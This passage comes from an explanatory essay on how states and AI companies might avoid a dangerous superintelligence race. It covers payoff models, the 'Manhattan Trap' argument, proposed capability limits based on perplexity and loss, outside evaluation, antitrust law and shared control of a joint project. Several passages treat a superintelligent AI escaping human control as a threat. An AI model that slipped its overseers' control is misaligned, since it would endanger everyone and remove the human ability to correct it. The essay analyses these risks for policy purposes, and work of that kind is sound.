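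In the harshest version, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both. At C = 3, falling from defeat to catastrophe is three times as bad as falling from victory to defeat. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these average payoffs:

| Outcome for a state | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
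| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

At C = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race. At C = 3 it is a stag hunt, in which each state pauses if it expects the other to. At C = 10 each state pauses whatever the other does. The first change happens at about C = 1.6 and the second at about C = 8.9.

A gap between the states has mixed effects. If one state leads by 0.2, a mutual pause is stable only when C is above 3.6, because the weaker state is more tempted to cut corners. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other, because the leader would pause whatever the weaker state did.

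Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps. Doubling this uncertainty in the model lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

The result depends heavily on how likely governments think a catastrophe is. If racing gives the same advantage in speed but governments put the risk at 5% instead of 15%, a mutual pause requires C to be above 6.8. At 1%, it requires C to be above 38. Disagreement about the risk can also prevent a mutual pause. If both governments have C = 3 but one estimates the risk at 15% and the other at 5%, the less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one then races too, because pausing alone would be worse.

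Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising. They cite researchers' warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This is good evidence about researchers and the public but weaker evidence about leaders. In September 2026 Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

The model also makes a pause look easier than it would be. In it, states can see each other's choices well enough for a promise to hold. The race ends when one state succeeds, and someone still wins even if both pause, so the model describes slower and safer development more than a lasting ban. A government that expected to get nothing from a ban would have less reason to join.

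### The Manhattan Trap and the case for a lead

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the usual argument for racing, that the first state with superintelligence will be able to defeat all others. If so, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous even for the likely winner. Rivals may attack it before it builds superintelligence. An AI that can defeat every army would be disastrous if it escaped control, and the few people who command it could use it to overthrow their own government.

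They conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, but this contradicts their description, so the two numbers are probably reversed. If so, restraint is the better choice for a state that is at least 11% sure its rival will also hold back, which supports their view that verification need not be perfect. But if a state that holds back alone would be permanently dominated, and that outcome is worth −10, it must be 58% sure.

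Another of their examples shows how the disagreement depends on estimates of risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they race. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse their decision.

Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres visible to satellites and would be separate from the ordinary economy. The second point is doubtful, since companies build frontier models partly to sell them to ordinary customers. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement could then delay superintelligence, but compliance would become harder to check.

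Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued instead in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could use part of that lead for safety work, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. The two-team race model described earlier supports part of his argument, because a leader that is further ahead can do more safety work without losing its lead.

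But a leader may use its advantage to make further progress. Rendall and colleagues also object that the plan assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would prioritize safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A Chinese planner who reads that has a reason to hurry, even if Amodei's purpose is to protect democracy. Keeping a lead would be most useful if the leader offered rivals a share of the benefits and accepted limits on itself before it won.

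### Limits agreed among companies

Companies could slow down before governments agree on anything, but each fears losing customers and influence to the others. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly want governments or other outsiders to impose restraint on everyone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

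On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick.

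*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from the evaluator METR who considers perplexity a better basis for limits than computing power, because companies keep learning to get more from the same chips. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point, so a lower number means better prediction. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called loss. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.8 to about 6.0.

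Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each company would individually adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve problems by practising. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning.

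Outsiders would also have to check the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how competition hinders such checks. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. A permanent inspector could see such evidence without publishing it, though rivals would then have to trust the inspector.

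Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. Limits that each company adopts on its own are legally safer than a contract, but talks between companies about when they will all slow down could still look like collusion. Congress could exempt safety limits from antitrust law. The government could also sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they cooperate for national defence.

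Military projects would be the largest gap. A company that applied a limit to every model it trains could not evade the limit by selling a more capable model to the Pentagon. But the company's promise would not bind a government that trained models in its own data centres, and the Pentagon wants to build such centres. OpenAI's proposal lists stronger national security as one reason to keep building smarter AI. A limit on superintelligence would also not cover autonomous drones and cyber weapons, for which Katzke and Futerman suggest separate agreements.

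### Who controls the controllers

The strongest objection to a joint project is that its members, or whoever seized it, could use it to coerce everyone else. A monopoly ends the race between projects but leaves the rest of the world with nothing to balance it. In a related point, OpenAI argues in its proposal that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. But more competitors usually mean more pressure to cut corners on safety, so governments have to weigh that danger against the danger of concentrated power.

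The danger exists inside countries too. A president who controlled a superintelligent system might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or taxpayers. Katzke and Futerman therefore want any such system to refuse unlawful orders, as a soldier should. That would help only if its developers could make it obey the law reliably, and if the people in charge could not retrain it in secret.

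The political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh draw on republican constitutionalism, the tradition of preventing tyranny by dividing power so that its holders restrain one another. In a joint project, separate bodies could run the system, authorise its uses and investigate abuse, with courts and legislatures able to stop it. Katzke and Futerman cite Deudney and Singh when they warn that superintelligence may be too powerful for any such limits to hold.

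Voting rules can reduce the danger considerably. Suppose five governments share a project, and each has an independent 10% chance of coming under leaders who would abuse it. If any one of them could use the system alone, the chance of abuse would be 41%. If three had to agree, it would be 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would make abuse even less likely, but a single government could then block an urgent and legitimate use, which raises again the dispute over Baruch's veto.

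Votes would not matter if the country that hosted the computers could seize them. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee's idea of spreading plants among several countries could help. The members could split the chips between countries and encrypt the model so that no host could run it alone. This would slow the project and might not stop a determined government with good engineers. A halt creates less of this danger than a joint project because nobody would have the system. However, whoever decided which countries could buy chips would still have a good deal of power over the others.
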